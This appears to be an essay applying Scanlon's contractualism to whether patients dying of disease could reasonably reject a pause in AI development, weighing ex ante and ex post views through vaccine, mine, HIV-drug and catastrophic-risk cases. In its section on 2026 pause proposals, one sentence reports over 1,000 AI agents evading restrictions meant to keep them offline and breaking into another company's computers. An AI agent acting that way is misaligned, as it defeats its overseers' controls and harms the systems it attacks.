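# Could people dying of disease reasonably reject an AI pause? Scanlon's contractualism applied

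## Scanlon's test and the people an AI pause would affect

An AI pause is a deliberate halt or slowdown in developing or deploying the most capable AI systems, meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Its supporters most fear that people will lose control of systems more capable than themselves and that everyone will die as a result. But many AI developers expect advanced AI to greatly speed up medical research. If they are right, a pause would also delay cures, and some people who are ill today would die before those cures arrived.

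Suppose governments agree on a two-year pause. A woman has an incurable disease, and her doctors expect her to live another eighteen months. Researchers might have found a treatment in time to save her if AI development had continued at full speed, but with the pause they very probably will not. In exchange, the pause lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would kill people in every country. Losses like hers are familiar from the history of medicine. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, recalls a father who died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

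A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total well-being they are expected to produce, would estimate the deaths with and without a pause and compare the totals. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a different test in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. Under his theory, contractualism, the pause is right only if those who impose it could justify it to each person it affects, including the dying woman. The standard cases in the literature on contractualism concern vaccines, landmines and drowning swimmers, so applying the theory to a pause extends what Scanlon and his colleagues wrote.

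### Pause proposals in late 2026

Calls for a halt grew louder in the autumn of 2026. In *Pause AI Development NOW*, Sanders (2026) argued for one by citing a recent incident in which over 1,000 OpenAI agents got round the restrictions meant to keep them offline and broke into another company's computers. Later that month Sanders, a US senator, and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department has set safety rules. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. On 12 September the four biggest AI labs endorsed a milder measure, a slower pace of development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models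 reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but distinguishes this "pacing" from halting. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legal speed limits instead. These include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, which the White House adviser David Sacks dismissed as regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, asked everyone building frontier AI to stop, but would let work continue on specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

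These proposals would burden a patient very differently. A 90-day wait would take up a sixth of the time the woman has left, while the Sanders–Casar pause would last until the new department had written its rules. The two years in the example match the longer end of the extra time Amodei has in mind.

### How the test works

Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that "no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for general agreement would disallow it. This means an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that someone could reasonably reject. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, the theory concerns what people have grounds to reject, whether or not anyone actually objects. A poll of patients or a petition would therefore not settle whether a pause is permissible.

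Under Scanlon's test, people accept or reject principles, not single acts. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon describes a principle as a claim that certain considerations are sufficient reason to act in a certain way under certain conditions. It makes sense to assess principles because living under one has effects that no single act has. Small burdens add up for the same person when many people act the same way. People also want assurance about what others may do to them or demand of them, and only a generally accepted principle can provide it.

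An example Scanlon takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows the difference this makes. If Grey gave up an organ, Grey would lose a few years of life and White would gain many more. If we consider only this transfer, White seems able to reject a principle that lets Grey keep the organ, since White has more at stake. Scanlon replies that if White rejects that principle, White's own hold on the organ also becomes insecure, because White would have to give it up as soon as someone else stood to gain more from it. This weakens White's reason for rejecting the principle, and Scanlon thinks it makes that reason insufficient, though he grants that others may dispute this.

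The principle behind a pause would be roughly that governments may delay a beneficial technology when the delay makes a catastrophe substantially less likely. The dying woman has a strong reason, as a patient, to object to this principle. She also has a reason to want it, because the technology might kill her too. Any verdict on the principle has to consider both reasons.

Only personal reasons count for or against a principle. A person may object because of how life under the principle would go for her, and may not object on behalf of a group or for the sake of the overall value of an outcome. This shuts out a common argument for a pause in its usual form. Someone who says that the survival of humanity is good in itself, or that a long future would contain an enormous amount of happiness, has not yet given a reason that contractualists can use. The argument has to become the complaint of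 some person who would lose something. (A complaint, in this literature, is one person's objection to a principle or policy, and its strength depends mainly on what that person stands to lose.)

But personal reasons can go beyond well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a principle that assigns burdens by race with one that assigns the same burdens at random. The person who bears the burden is equally badly off under both, but she has an extra objection to the racial principle because it fails to respect her as a person. A patient might have a similar objection to a pause if the officials who designed it had treated the sick as expendable. She would be objecting to how they reached the decision, and would not have this objection to an equally long pause if its designers had given her interests proper weight.

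Scanlon assesses objections to a principle by what people in a given position generally have reason to want, not by the quirks of particular individuals. As Suikkanen (2019) explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, we imagine that people generally adopt a principle, look at the positions this puts them in, and ask what objections a person could make from each position. In one standard illustration, a city must dig up hazardous waste and warns its residents to stay indoors. A woman known as Curious climbs the barriers because the warnings have made her want to look, and the fumes damage her lungs. She would have been safer if the officials had kept the work secret, but she cannot reject a policy of public warnings on that ground, because people in general have good reason to want control over their exposure to danger.

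"Patient who dies during the pause" is a standpoint in this sense. It covers the woman with eighteen months to live and everyone else in her position. The strength of an objection from this standpoint does not depend on how much any particular patient fears death.

The last part of the test compares people's burdens. Under Scanlon's rule, which Suikkanen calls the Greater Burden Principle, it is unreasonable to reject a principle because of the burden it puts on you if every alternative would put a much greater burden on someone else. The contractualist therefore finds the strongest complaint any one person has against each option, and picks the option whose strongest complaint is weakest. The contractualist compares one person's complaint with another's and may not add up the complaints of different people.

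*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) gives a case that distinguishes contractualism from utilitarianism. We can either save Ann from a terminal illness or spare any number of other people a mild headache. A utilitarian would spare the headaches if there were enough of them, because the total relief would outweigh saving Ann's life. A contractualist would save Ann however many people had headaches, because none of them would have a complaint nearly as strong as hers.

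Scanlon has since given up the strict form of the pairwise rule. He now thinks that a person who rejects a principle must consider the reasons of everyone on the other side, not just the strongest one. The rejection must still rest on one person's own reason. The pairwise version remains the natural starting point because most of the debate about risk developed around it.

Comparing people in pairs does not settle the question of a pause as quickly as it settles the case of Ann and the headaches. The patient may die because of the pause, and another person may die in the catastrophe, so neither can call the other's possible loss trivial. The difference between their positions is how likely each loss is, and contractualists disagree about how likelihood should affect a complaint.

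### Prospects and outcomes in the Mass Vaccination case

Philosophers usually explain that disagreement with a case from Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). A virus will kill one million young children unless we act, and we can produce only one vaccine. Frick compares Vaccine 1 with Vaccine 2 in one version and with Vaccine 3 in another, while Rüger compares all three together.

| | What happens | Strongest complaint, judged by outcomes | Strongest complaint, judged by prospects |
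|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Every child lives, with one leg permanently paralysed | A paralysed leg | Certainty of a paralysed leg |
| Vaccine 2 | Each child has an independent 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | Death | A 0.1% risk of death |
| Vaccine 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy; 1,000 known children die, because the vaccine cannot work for their genotype | Death | Certainty of death |

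Ex post contractualists measure complaints by the outcomes people end up with. They expect about 1,000 deaths under Vaccine 2. They cannot say who will die, but the chance that every child survives is 0.999^1,000,000, which is less than 1 in 10^434. So they can be sure that at least one child will die, and they count that child's complaint in full.

Rüger uses a scale on which full health is 10, life with a paralysed leg is 8 and death is 0. Rüger counts the loss to a child who dies under Vaccine 2 as 8 rather than 10, because under Vaccine 1 that child would have lived with a paralysed leg. A child who is paralysed under Vaccine 1 loses at most 2. The stronger complaint is against Vaccine 2, so ex post contractualists choose Vaccine 1. They choose it over Vaccine 3 for the same reason. They are probably indifferent between Vaccines 2 and 3, because under either one some child dies who would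 almost certainly have been healthy under the other.

Ex ante contractualists measure each person's complaint by their prospects before anyone knows the outcome. They discount the complaint a person would have if the harm were certain, reducing it in proportion to how unlikely the harm is. As Suikkanen describes it, when a person faces several possible burdens, they multiply each burden by its probability and add the results. This adds up burdens only within one person's life, so the ban on adding up different people's complaints still holds.

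On the same scale, a child's complaint against Vaccine 2, when the alternative is Vaccine 1, is now 0.1% of 8, or 0.008. Her complaint against Vaccine 1 is that she would miss a 99.9% chance of full health, which is worth 2 points, so it comes to 1.998. Vaccine 2 wins easily for every child, since all of them have the same prospects. Ex ante contractualists still choose Vaccine 1 over Vaccine 3, because the complaint of a child who is certain to die is not discounted. They also choose Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 3, because under Vaccine 3 each of the 1,000 loses her whole life, whereas Vaccine 2 exposes each of the other 999,000 children to a 0.1% risk of death.

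The two versions therefore differ on Vaccines 1 and 2, and on whether it matters that we know who will die. About 1,000 children die under Vaccine 2 and exactly 1,000 under Vaccine 3, but Frick distinguishes knowing "that someone will die" from there being "someone whom we know will die". The victims of Vaccine 3 are identified people, because we know which individuals will die, while those of Vaccine 2 are statistical people, because we know only that some members of a group will.

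Contractualists still disagree about which version is right. Scanlon defended the ex post version in 1998 and later moved to the ex ante one, crediting an early draft of Frick's paper. Frick defends the ex ante version by arguing that Vaccine 2 is in every child's interest at the time of choice. Rüger replies that this version gives too much weight to whether we can identify the victims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contractualists now hold either the ex ante version or a hybrid of the two.

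The strength of the dying woman's complaint depends greatly on whether we judge it by prospects or by outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the pause lowers her chance of a cure by two percentage points. If we judge by prospects, her complaint is one fiftieth as strong as that of someone the pause is certain to kill. If we judge by outcomes, any patient who dies under the pause and whom AI would otherwise have saved has a complaint at full strength. Both methods also apply to a person whom an AI catastrophe would kill.

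Two features of Mass Vaccination need care when we apply it to AI. The first is the meaning of "chance", which Frick uses for uncertainty in our knowledge, not randomness in nature. That suits the pause, since estimates of AI risk and forecasts of cures are both claims about what the evidence supports. The second is that each child under Vaccine 2 runs an independent risk, which is why we can predict the number of deaths so well. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would be a correlated risk, one that befalls everyone exposed to it or no one, so we cannot be sure in advance that it will have any victims. Cures are partly correlated too, since a treatment for the woman's disease will arrive in time for many patients who share it or for none of them. Across many diseases, though, we can be more confident that a delay will result in someone's death.

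### The people whom a pause would affect

Patients who will die soon have the most obvious complaint. They include people with a diagnosis and a prognosis, like the woman in the example. This group is much larger than the group the pause would harm, because many of these patients would die before a cure arrived even if AI development went ahead at full speed. Nobody can say beforehand which of them the pause would deprive of a cure.

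Other living people make up most of the world. Most of them will outlive a two-year pause and can benefit from cures that arrive late. Some will fall ill during the pause and die of something that faster research might have treated. When the decision is made, they are statistical people who do not know they are in danger. Healthy people could also lose decades of life if AI goes badly wrong.

Contractualists can include children who will be born over the next few years, even though they do not exist yet. The test is whether a person could reasonably object, and we can ask that about someone who will be alive later because no one has to strike a bargain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a power plant that will leak radiation in the future: the people it will make ill may have good grounds to object to building it now. A child born next year would have nearly a whole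 life to lose in a catastrophe.

If a catastrophe ends humanity, later generations will never exist. Many advocates of AI safety consider this the largest loss, but it is hard to state as a complaint, because someone who never lives does not seem to have a standpoint from which to object.

Everyone alive now, and every child born before a catastrophe, also faces the risk the pause is meant to reduce. Some experts think the risk is very large. Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI leads to everyone's death at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. If AI development went ahead and gave the woman her cure, she would spend her extra years exposed to the same danger as her neighbours. If no cure came, she would be exposed for eighteen months at most, and would have much less to gain from a pause than a healthy woman of twenty.

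## The case for the patients, judged by each person's prospects

Ex ante contractualists discount both the dying woman's complaint and the complaints of healthy people who fear a catastrophe. If a cure was likely and the catastrophe was not, her complaint may be stronger than anyone else's. The argument for judging complaints this way begins with a choice that affects only one person.

### One child at a time

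Rüger calls one child in Mass Vaccination Ann. Vaccine 1 would give her a life worth 8 out of 10, with one leg paralysed, while Vaccine 2 has an expected value of 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99. Anyone who cared only about what is best for Ann would pick Vaccine 2. The exact value of life with a paralysed leg hardly matters, since Vaccine 2 is better for her as long as that value is below 9.99.

Every other child has the same prospects as Ann. Frick therefore breaks the choice for a million children into a million choices for one child each, and Vaccine 2 is the better choice in each. If we choose it, we can tell every child, even those for whom it fails, that we did what was best for them given what we knew. We could not say this to any of them if we chose Vaccine 1. The general rule behind this reasoning is the ex ante Pareto principle, under which we should choose an option if it gives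 every person higher expected utility (that is, better prospects) than any other option.

Frick challenges the ex post view with the case of Clara, a child who faces the same choice alone. As Suikkanen explains, Clara has no complaint if she takes Vaccine 2 and dies, because it was a good bet for her. A child who dies as one of the million took the same bet. The only difference is that someone else would almost certainly have died if this child had not, and it is hard to see why that strengthens the child's complaint. Frick suspects that the ex post view adds up complaints after all, across the different ways things could have turned out.

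Another reason Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view is that it seems to let officials pick a few people at random and force them to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. If the experiments produced enough medical knowledge, a rule allowing them would improve everyone's prospects before anyone was picked, and ex ante contractualists would seem to have no objection to it. Frick answers with a "decomposition test". When people carry out a policy in stages, they must be able to justify what they do at each stage to each person at that time. The rule fails this test because the researchers couldn't justify the experiment to an unwilling subject, whose prospects by then are terrible.

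This test strengthens the patients' case against a pause. A government might tell the dying woman that when she was healthy and had no idea she would fall ill, she would have welcomed a rule permitting pauses. She may well agree, but that is not enough under the decomposition test. The government is imposing the pause now, when she has eighteen months to live, so it has to justify the pause by her present prospects.

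Scanlon's later change of mind gives this approach some support. An example from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve persuaded him that there was a problem in how contractualism handled risk. In *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska*, Scanlon (2013) argued that we should sometimes take the risk of harm into account ex ante. Suikkanen reads this as endorsing the ex ante view, but because Scanlon says only "sometimes", he may still judge some cases by outcomes. Anyone who relies on his authority to defend the patients has to show that a pause is not one of those cases.

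### When no option is best for everyone

The ex ante Pareto principle does not settle whether to pause AI, because neither a pause nor full speed is best for everyone. A pause would improve the prospects of most healthy people and could worsen the woman's. Frick calls such cases "competitive ex ante", meaning that whichever option we choose, someone's prospects are worse than they could have been. Contractualists then have to decide by the strongest individual complaint.

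In Frick's example, a miner called Jones is stuck in a mineshaft and will die unless we pay for an expensive rescue. We could instead spend the same resources on making the mine safer for the 100 other people who will work there, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average and the rescue would save one, but Frick would rescue Jones. If we had to choose between saving one person from certain death and cutting one other person's risk from 3% to 1%, we should clearly save the first. Each of the 100 miners has the same claim as that other person, and contractualists may not add their claims together, so Jones has the strongest claim.

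A patient could be in Jones's position, and this is where the ex ante case for the patients is strongest. Suppose researchers expect the next generation of AI models to deliver a treatment for the woman's disease within a year, so that she has an 80% chance of survival without a pause and none with it, while the pause would cut everyone else's risk of dying in a catastrophe from 3% to 1%. If we treat each death as an equal loss and ignore the small benefit the pause brings her, her complaint is forty times as strong as anyone else's. It would remain the strongest complaint even if the pause lowered the risk for billions of people.

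Jones has a strong claim because our decision makes a huge difference to his chances, but a pause does not make such a difference to every patient who is near death. In the earlier illustration, the pause lowered the woman's chance of a cure by two percentage points, the same amount each of the 100 miners loses if we rescue Jones. Her complaint would then be no stronger than that of a healthy person whose risk the pause lowered by two points.

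The woman's complaint could even be weaker, because we must also consider how much life each person would lose. If a cure would give her thirty more years and a catastrophe would cost a twenty-year-old sixty, her complaint is stronger only if the pause lowers her chance of survival by more than twice as many percentage points as it raises the twenty-year-old's. The ex ante case for the patients therefore depends heavily on how likely the cure was to arrive in time.

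We might also compare AI development with air travel. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses a case in which some people benefit from flying while others never fly but live under the flight paths. Each person on the ground has a one in a million lifetime chance of being severely injured by falling debris. Ten million people live there, so we should expect about ten injuries. Ex ante contractualists still permit flying, because a ban would be a certain loss to each traveller and the risk to each person below is tiny.

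Patients waiting for AI cures resemble the travellers, and people who would get nothing from AI except the danger resemble those on the ground. But this comparison makes AI development look much safer than many experts think it is. A 3% risk of death is 30,000 times the risk from the debris. Endörfer also thinks the ex ante view is callous to the victims of air travel. If a farmer loses an arm to debris, we seem to owe him full compensation, but the view supports only a payment discounted by how unlikely the injury was. Compensation would be impossible after an AI catastrophe that killed everyone.

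If 1,000 other miners work in the mine, rescuing Jones would lead to about twenty deaths on average, and Frick concedes that ex ante contractualism "goes too far" when it requires us to rescue him. Frick thinks we should let Jones die at some number of expected deaths, which might be higher or lower than twenty. Frick would justify this with a moral principle from outside contractualism, such as concern for the much greater loss of life. Two percentage points of risk for each of eight billion people come to 160 million expected deaths, so anyone who uses the argument on behalf of patients has to explain why Frick's concession does not apply to a pause.

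### Scarce HIV drugs

Health officials face choices like the one in the mine whenever they divide a budget between treatment and prevention. Treatment helps people already in great danger, while prevention may save more lives by slightly lowering the risk for many more people. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, argues that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions in many such cases, though it may be impossible to make it fit all of them.

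The closest medical precedent for the dispute about a pause began when trials showed that the drugs doctors used to treat HIV could also stop people from catching it. Many poor countries did not have enough of these drugs even for patients who were already ill. Macklin and Cowan (2012), in *Given Financial Constraints, It Would Be Unethical To Divert Antiretroviral Drugs*, described three groups who would compete for the supply:

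- patients with advanced disease, who would die without the drugs;
- people with HIV who were not yet ill enough to qualify for treatment, but who would benefit from starting early and would be much less likely to infect their partners (one trial found a 96% drop in transmission);
- uninfected people at high risk, who could take the drugs as protection.

Macklin and Cowan gave priority to treating the sick. They recognised a utilitarian duty to prevent as many deaths as possible, but thought that three other principles together outweighed it. The rule of rescue obliges us to save identified people whose lives are in imminent danger, even if doing so saves fewer lives overall. The principle of urgent need gives people with more urgent needs a stronger claim. The prioritarian principle favours whoever is worst off, and a sick person is worse off than a healthy person who might become infected.

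They also argued that even HIV patients in the early stages were virtually certain to benefit from the drugs, whereas protection for the uninfected depended on healthy people taking them consistently. Macklin and Cowan concluded that it would be unethical to "deliberately watch patients with treatable HIV/AIDS worsen and die" so that uninfected people could have the drugs. They gave second priority to early treatment of people with HIV, who would eventually need the drugs anyway.

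The philosophers Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler had argued for the opposite priority three years earlier. They held that if every life has equal value, it is better to save more lives, provided we select the beneficiaries fairly. They also thought the principle of urgent need suited temporary shortages, but the shortage of money for HIV would last.

Frick's chapter on the same dispute argues from contractualism, which Macklin and Cowan did not do. Rüger cites it for the premise used in the mine case, that people have a stronger claim to escape a harm that is certain than to escape the same harm when it is only possible. This premise is enough to put patients with advanced disease first, even without a rule of rescue, because they will die if they don't get the drugs, while each uninfected person has a good chance of staying healthy.

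The bioethicist Stuart Rennie replied directly to Macklin and Cowan in *Ethical Use of Antiretroviral Resources for HIV Prevention in Resource Poor Settings*, charging them with assuming what they needed to prove. The rule of rescue already assumes that identified people in danger now matter more than people who will be in danger later. The other two principles have the same problem, because people who catch HIV for lack of prevention will one day be urgently ill and among the worst off. For every 100 patients who started treatment each year, another 200 people became infected.

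Rennie also thought their position was inconsistent. If their principles rule out giving drugs to uninfected people while patients go without, those principles should also rule out early treatment and spending on condoms, both of which Macklin and Cowan accepted. He thought it could be right to use some of the drugs for prevention, depending on how well this worked and on local conditions. He admitted that such a policy "implies tolerance of some sacrifice in human lives". He still thought doctors in a clinic should treat the sick first, but he doubted that the same priority should govern national policy, where officials also have a duty to control the epidemic.

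Rennie's charge of circularity is a stronger objection to the rule of rescue than to Frick's argument. An ex ante contractualist can agree that a death in ten years is as bad as a death today and still put the patient first, because she is much more likely to die without the drug than any one uninfected person is. Rennie's point about policy is harder to answer, since a pause would also be a policy, and the officials who impose it would be responsible for everyone's safety.

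The precedent is only partly like a pause. HIV drugs already existed and worked, so a patient who went without them lost an almost certain benefit. A pause would deprive a patient of only a chance at an AI cure, so the precedent makes her complaint look stronger than it is. But patients have a better case against a pause than HIV patients had against prevention. Rennie could be sure that many people would catch HIV without more prevention, because so many were running the risk separately. An AI catastrophe might never happen even without a pause, in which case some patients would have died because of the pause without anyone being saved.

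### Malaria nets and human extinction

Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* comes closer to the subject of AI. The essay, from a think tank that studies how to do the most good, asks whether donors should give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets, or to reducing the risk of human extinction. It asks us to imagine explaining ourselves to a desperately poor person whose child may die because we gave the money to reducing extinction risk. The dying woman could ask a government for the same kind of explanation.

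The argument assumes ex ante contractualism and relies on a case about a woman called Amy. She has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. We can remove either Amy's risk or the risk to the others. Helping the 200 would save two lives on average, four times as many as helping Amy. Rethink Priorities thinks we should probably still help Amy, because she has much more at stake than any one of the others. The essay allows for partial aggregation, the view that we may add up complaints that are strong enough to be relevant to the strongest one. On this view, the complaints of 1,000 people who each have a 49% chance of dying could together outweigh the complaint of one person with a 50% chance.

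Rethink Priorities argues that donors who pay for bednets help people in a position like Amy's. Their money significantly lowers the risk of death for some poor people, while money for preventing extinction lowers everyone's risk by a minute amount. The essay mentions a common assumption that such efforts might reduce the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point.

People who do not yet exist have even weaker claims on this view. Any particular future person is extremely unlikely to be born, since a man produces about two trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has about 350,000 eggs. The chance that a donation made now will help that person is smaller still. Rethink Priorities notes that Emma Curran, whose case of ten patients also concerns AI, has defended a similar ranking of present over future people on ex post grounds.

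The ranking holds only if other things are equal, and it does not favour every programme that helps the poor. Bednets are also not a close match for Amy's case, because donors usually cannot tell which child a net will save, so each child in the region may get only a fairly small reduction in risk. Rethink Priorities accepts this, and its argument requires only that the reduction be much larger than the one from work to prevent extinction.

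AI is the main exception. Rethink Priorities concedes that preventing an AI catastrophe would clearly beat fighting poverty, even for a contractualist, if the catastrophe were likely enough and donors could do enough to prevent it. The catastrophe would also have to come soon enough to kill people alive now, because future people's claims are so weak. Rethink Priorities doubts that most people's estimates of the risk, and of what donors can do about it, are high enough to meet these conditions.

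A worldwide pause might do far more than a donation. Suppose the chance of AI killing everyone is 50%, as Irving estimates, and a pause would remove a tenth of that risk. Each person's risk would then fall by five percentage points, which is 500 times the one basis point in the essay. If deaths count equally, a patient who loses two points from her chance of a cure would have a weaker complaint than a healthy person who would otherwise bear those five points of risk. A patient whose chance of survival falls from 80% to nothing would still have a much stronger complaint than the healthy person.

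## The case for the patients, judged by outcomes

Someone who dies in an AI catastrophe loses as much as a patient who dies during a pause, and often more, because most people have longer to live than the patient. If we judge by prospects, that loss counts only as a few percentage points of risk. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that the ex post version, which looks at how people's lives turn out, does not count the loss in full either, and so does not favour a pause as we might expect. Her target is longtermism, the view that we should give priority to the far future because so many people may live in it, but her main example is about AI.

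### Ten patients and a one-in-a-million risk

Arthur, a philanthropist, can afford either to treat ten patients or to fund AI security research. The patients will certainly die without the treatment and almost certainly live with it. The research would protect a country of 100 million people, who each face a one-in-a-million risk of being killed by an AI catastrophe in their lifetimes. It would halve that risk, reducing expected deaths from 100 to 50, and so would save 40 more lives in expectation than the treatment.

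Curran calls this case Catastrophic Risk. Ex ante contractualists would pay for the treatment, because each patient stands to lose an almost certain chance of survival and each citizen stands to lose a five-in-ten-million chance. A patient's complaint is therefore about two million times as strong as a citizen's.

Curran rejects an argument for funding the research that ex post contractualists might seem bound to accept. It says that 100 citizens will die if Arthur treats the patients, whereas ten patients and 50 citizens will die if he funds the research, so funding it results in 40 fewer complaints of death. Curran objects that there is no possible outcome in which 100 citizens die, or 50. The catastrophe will either kill all 100 million or not happen at all, and even without the research there is a 99.9999% chance that nobody dies.

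Curran therefore considers each of the 100 million possible victims separately. The research lowers each one's chance of dying by five in ten million, so she discounts each of their complaints by 99.99995%. She hardly discounts the patients' complaints, because they will almost certainly die without the treatment and survive with it. When Arthur compares the complaints one to one, any patient's is far stronger than any citizen's, so he has to pay for the treatment. Curran thinks he would have to do so even if he could add some complaints together.

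### Independent and correlated risks

Arthur's choice would look different if each citizen ran a separate risk, like the children under Vaccine 2. About 100 citizens would then die without the research and about 50 with it. Arthur could tell the ten patients that treating them would have left about 50 other people to die. In Catastrophic Risk he cannot tell them this, because he is almost certain that nobody else would die if he treated them. Curran holds that expected numbers of deaths matter when they reflect what we actually expect to happen, because we can use that to justify ourselves to people. In his view, they have no moral importance of their own.

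In the independent version, nobody can name the 50 people. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) explains how ex post contractualists can still give them complaints. We rank everyone by how badly a policy turns out for them, refer to "the worst-off person", "the second worst-off person", whoever they turn out to be, and discount each complaint by the chance that the person in that place comes to no harm. If the risks are independent, the 75th worst-off citizen in Arthur's country is more than 99% likely to die without the research and less than 1% likely to die with it, so their complaint is nearly as strong as a patient's. Curran simplifies these to 50 complaints of death. Many contractualists think we may save the larger group when the complaints on both sides are equally strong, and on that view Arthur should fund the research.

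Steuwer compares three ways a government might endanger 40 million Californians while averting a larger disaster. In each, every Californian has a one in 40 million chance of dying, so the expected number of deaths is one.

| | How people might die | Chance that anyone dies | Strongest complaint, judged by outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | A giant roulette wheel picks one Californian at random and kills them | 100% | A full complaint of death |
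| Guns | A separate gun points at each Californian, and each has a one in 40 million chance of firing | About 63% | 63% of a complaint of death |
| Gas | A gas has a one in 40 million chance of turning toxic, in which case it kills everyone | One in 40 million | One 40-millionth of a complaint of death |

The government could avoid all of these by choosing a measure that would cause a man in Florida to lose his leg. In Wheel, ex post contractualists would choose that measure, because someone in California will certainly die otherwise. In Gas they would not, because each Californian's complaint is trivial next to the loss of a leg. When everyone shares the same fate, a named Californian and "the worst-off Californian" have the same chance of dying, so judging by prospects gives the same answer as judging by outcomes.

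An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would be like Gas, so switching from the ex ante to the ex post version changes nothing for its possible victims. This assumes that ex post contractualists discount harms by how unlikely they are.

Why should they discount at all, if they meant to judge by outcomes? Curran answered this in the comments under *Summary: Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, an online digest of an earlier draft of her paper. Suppose we can cure someone's terrible migraine, but doing so creates a one in 100 billion chance that a bystander will die. Without discounting, we would be weighing a migraine against a death, and we would have to leave the migraine untreated. The philosopher Richard Chappell asked her why people should have a complaint about a harm that might never happen, rather than only if it occurs. Curran replied that we would then have to wait for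 the outcome before we knew what to do, and the theory is supposed to help us decide.

Some ex post contractualists compromise by counting a complaint in full when harm is certain and judging by prospects otherwise. Steuwer shows that this gives freak events too much influence. If a coin toss will harm one person on heads and another on tails, someone seems sure to be harmed. But the coin could land on its edge and harm no one, and this remote possibility would be enough to change how we judge the whole case. Discounting complaints gradually as harm becomes less likely avoids the problem.

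However, Steuwer thinks ex post contractualists would also like to treat Wheel, Guns and Gas alike, because one person dies in each on average and a death is no less bad when other people die too. They cannot do this if they discount. Steuwer counts this conflict against the ex post view and prefers a version of the ex ante view.

### What changes when the intervention is a pause

Curran's argument depends on how little Arthur's money would lower the citizens' risk of dying, not on how small that risk is to begin with. If they had a one in two chance of dying and the research still lowered it by only five in ten million, their complaints would be just as weak. She thinks most attempts to help people in the far future would also improve their chances only slightly, because we cannot confidently control events that far ahead. She allows for exceptions, such as leaving money in trust.

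A pause addresses a danger that many people expect within their own lifetimes, so this reason for expecting a tiny effect does not apply. In the earlier illustration, a pause lowered each person's risk by five percentage points, 100,000 times the reduction in Arthur's case. A citizen's complaint would be a twentieth as strong as that of someone who faces certain death, which is no longer negligible.

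Curran also concedes that her argument may weaken where the risk is already large. People who are likely to die in a catastrophe are badly off in expectation, and we may have to give extra weight to helping the badly off. But this does not clearly favour a pause, because a patient with eighteen months to live is worse off than someone with a 50% chance of dying in a catastrophe, and the extra weight would strengthen the patient's complaint too. The concession helps supporters of a pause more if they compare whole lives, since a child who dies in a catastrophe at five has had a much worse life than a patient who dies at sixty.

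The patients' side of the comparison also changes, because a pause deprives each patient of only a chance of a cure. But if we judge by outcomes, we have to ask whether somebody will die because of the pause, even if we cannot say who.

Suppose a pause lowers the chance of survival by two percentage points for each of a million patients, and that their fates are independent. About 20,000 of them will die because of it. We can be practically certain that at least one will, so that person's complaint has full strength. The complaint of someone who would die in the catastrophe is still only a twentieth as strong, because the catastrophe is a correlated risk. Judging by outcomes therefore gives the strongest complaint to a patient, whereas judging by prospects gave it to the healthy, at five points against two. This argument applies Curran's method to a pause, which she does not discuss.

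The reversal depends on cures arriving separately. Suppose instead there is a 2% chance that AI will transform medicine in time to save all million patients and a 98% chance that it will save none. The patients' complaints then shrink to two points again, and the healthy win. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Faster AI might fail to produce most of the cures people hope for, but researchers are working on many diseases, and delaying even one successful cure could cause someone to die.

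If we treat every death as an equal loss, the patients have the stronger complaint whenever the chance that at least one patient dies because of a pause exceeds the reduction in the chance of catastrophe. Counting years of life helps the other side somewhat. If a cure would give a patient thirty more years and a catastrophe would take eighty from a newborn, the newborn's complaint is stronger once the pause lowers the risk by more than 37.5 percentage points, and few people would claim that a two-year pause lowers it that much.

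This result should make us uneasy, because the comparison comes out the same whether 20,000 patients or one would die because of the pause, and whether the catastrophe would kill the people of one city or everyone on Earth. Supporters of a pause could also use the same method. If a pause would prevent smaller accidents, such as hospital software failures that each killed a few people, we might be nearly certain that it would save someone, and that person would also have a full-strength complaint. The strongest complaints would then tie, and we would have to ask how many people were on each side.

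Francis (2024) raises a deeper objection in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, that no actual person seems to hold the full-strength complaint. Suppose 99 million people must each take one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and whoever holds the winning ticket dies, so there is a 99% chance that someone will die. If we could either stop the lottery or save 99 million other people from broken fingers, ex post contractualists would stop the lottery, because they give "the person who dies" a nearly full-strength complaint of death. Now suppose only one man, Bill, has to take a ticket. We could surely leave him in the lottery and prevent the broken fingers, just as we may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital at a tiny risk to pedestrians.

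Bill's own risk is the same in both cases. Francis argues that the strength of his complaint cannot depend on whether other people are in danger with him, because contractualists are supposed to consider people one at a time. Considered individually, none of the 99 million faces more than a one in 100 million risk, so none of them has a strong complaint.

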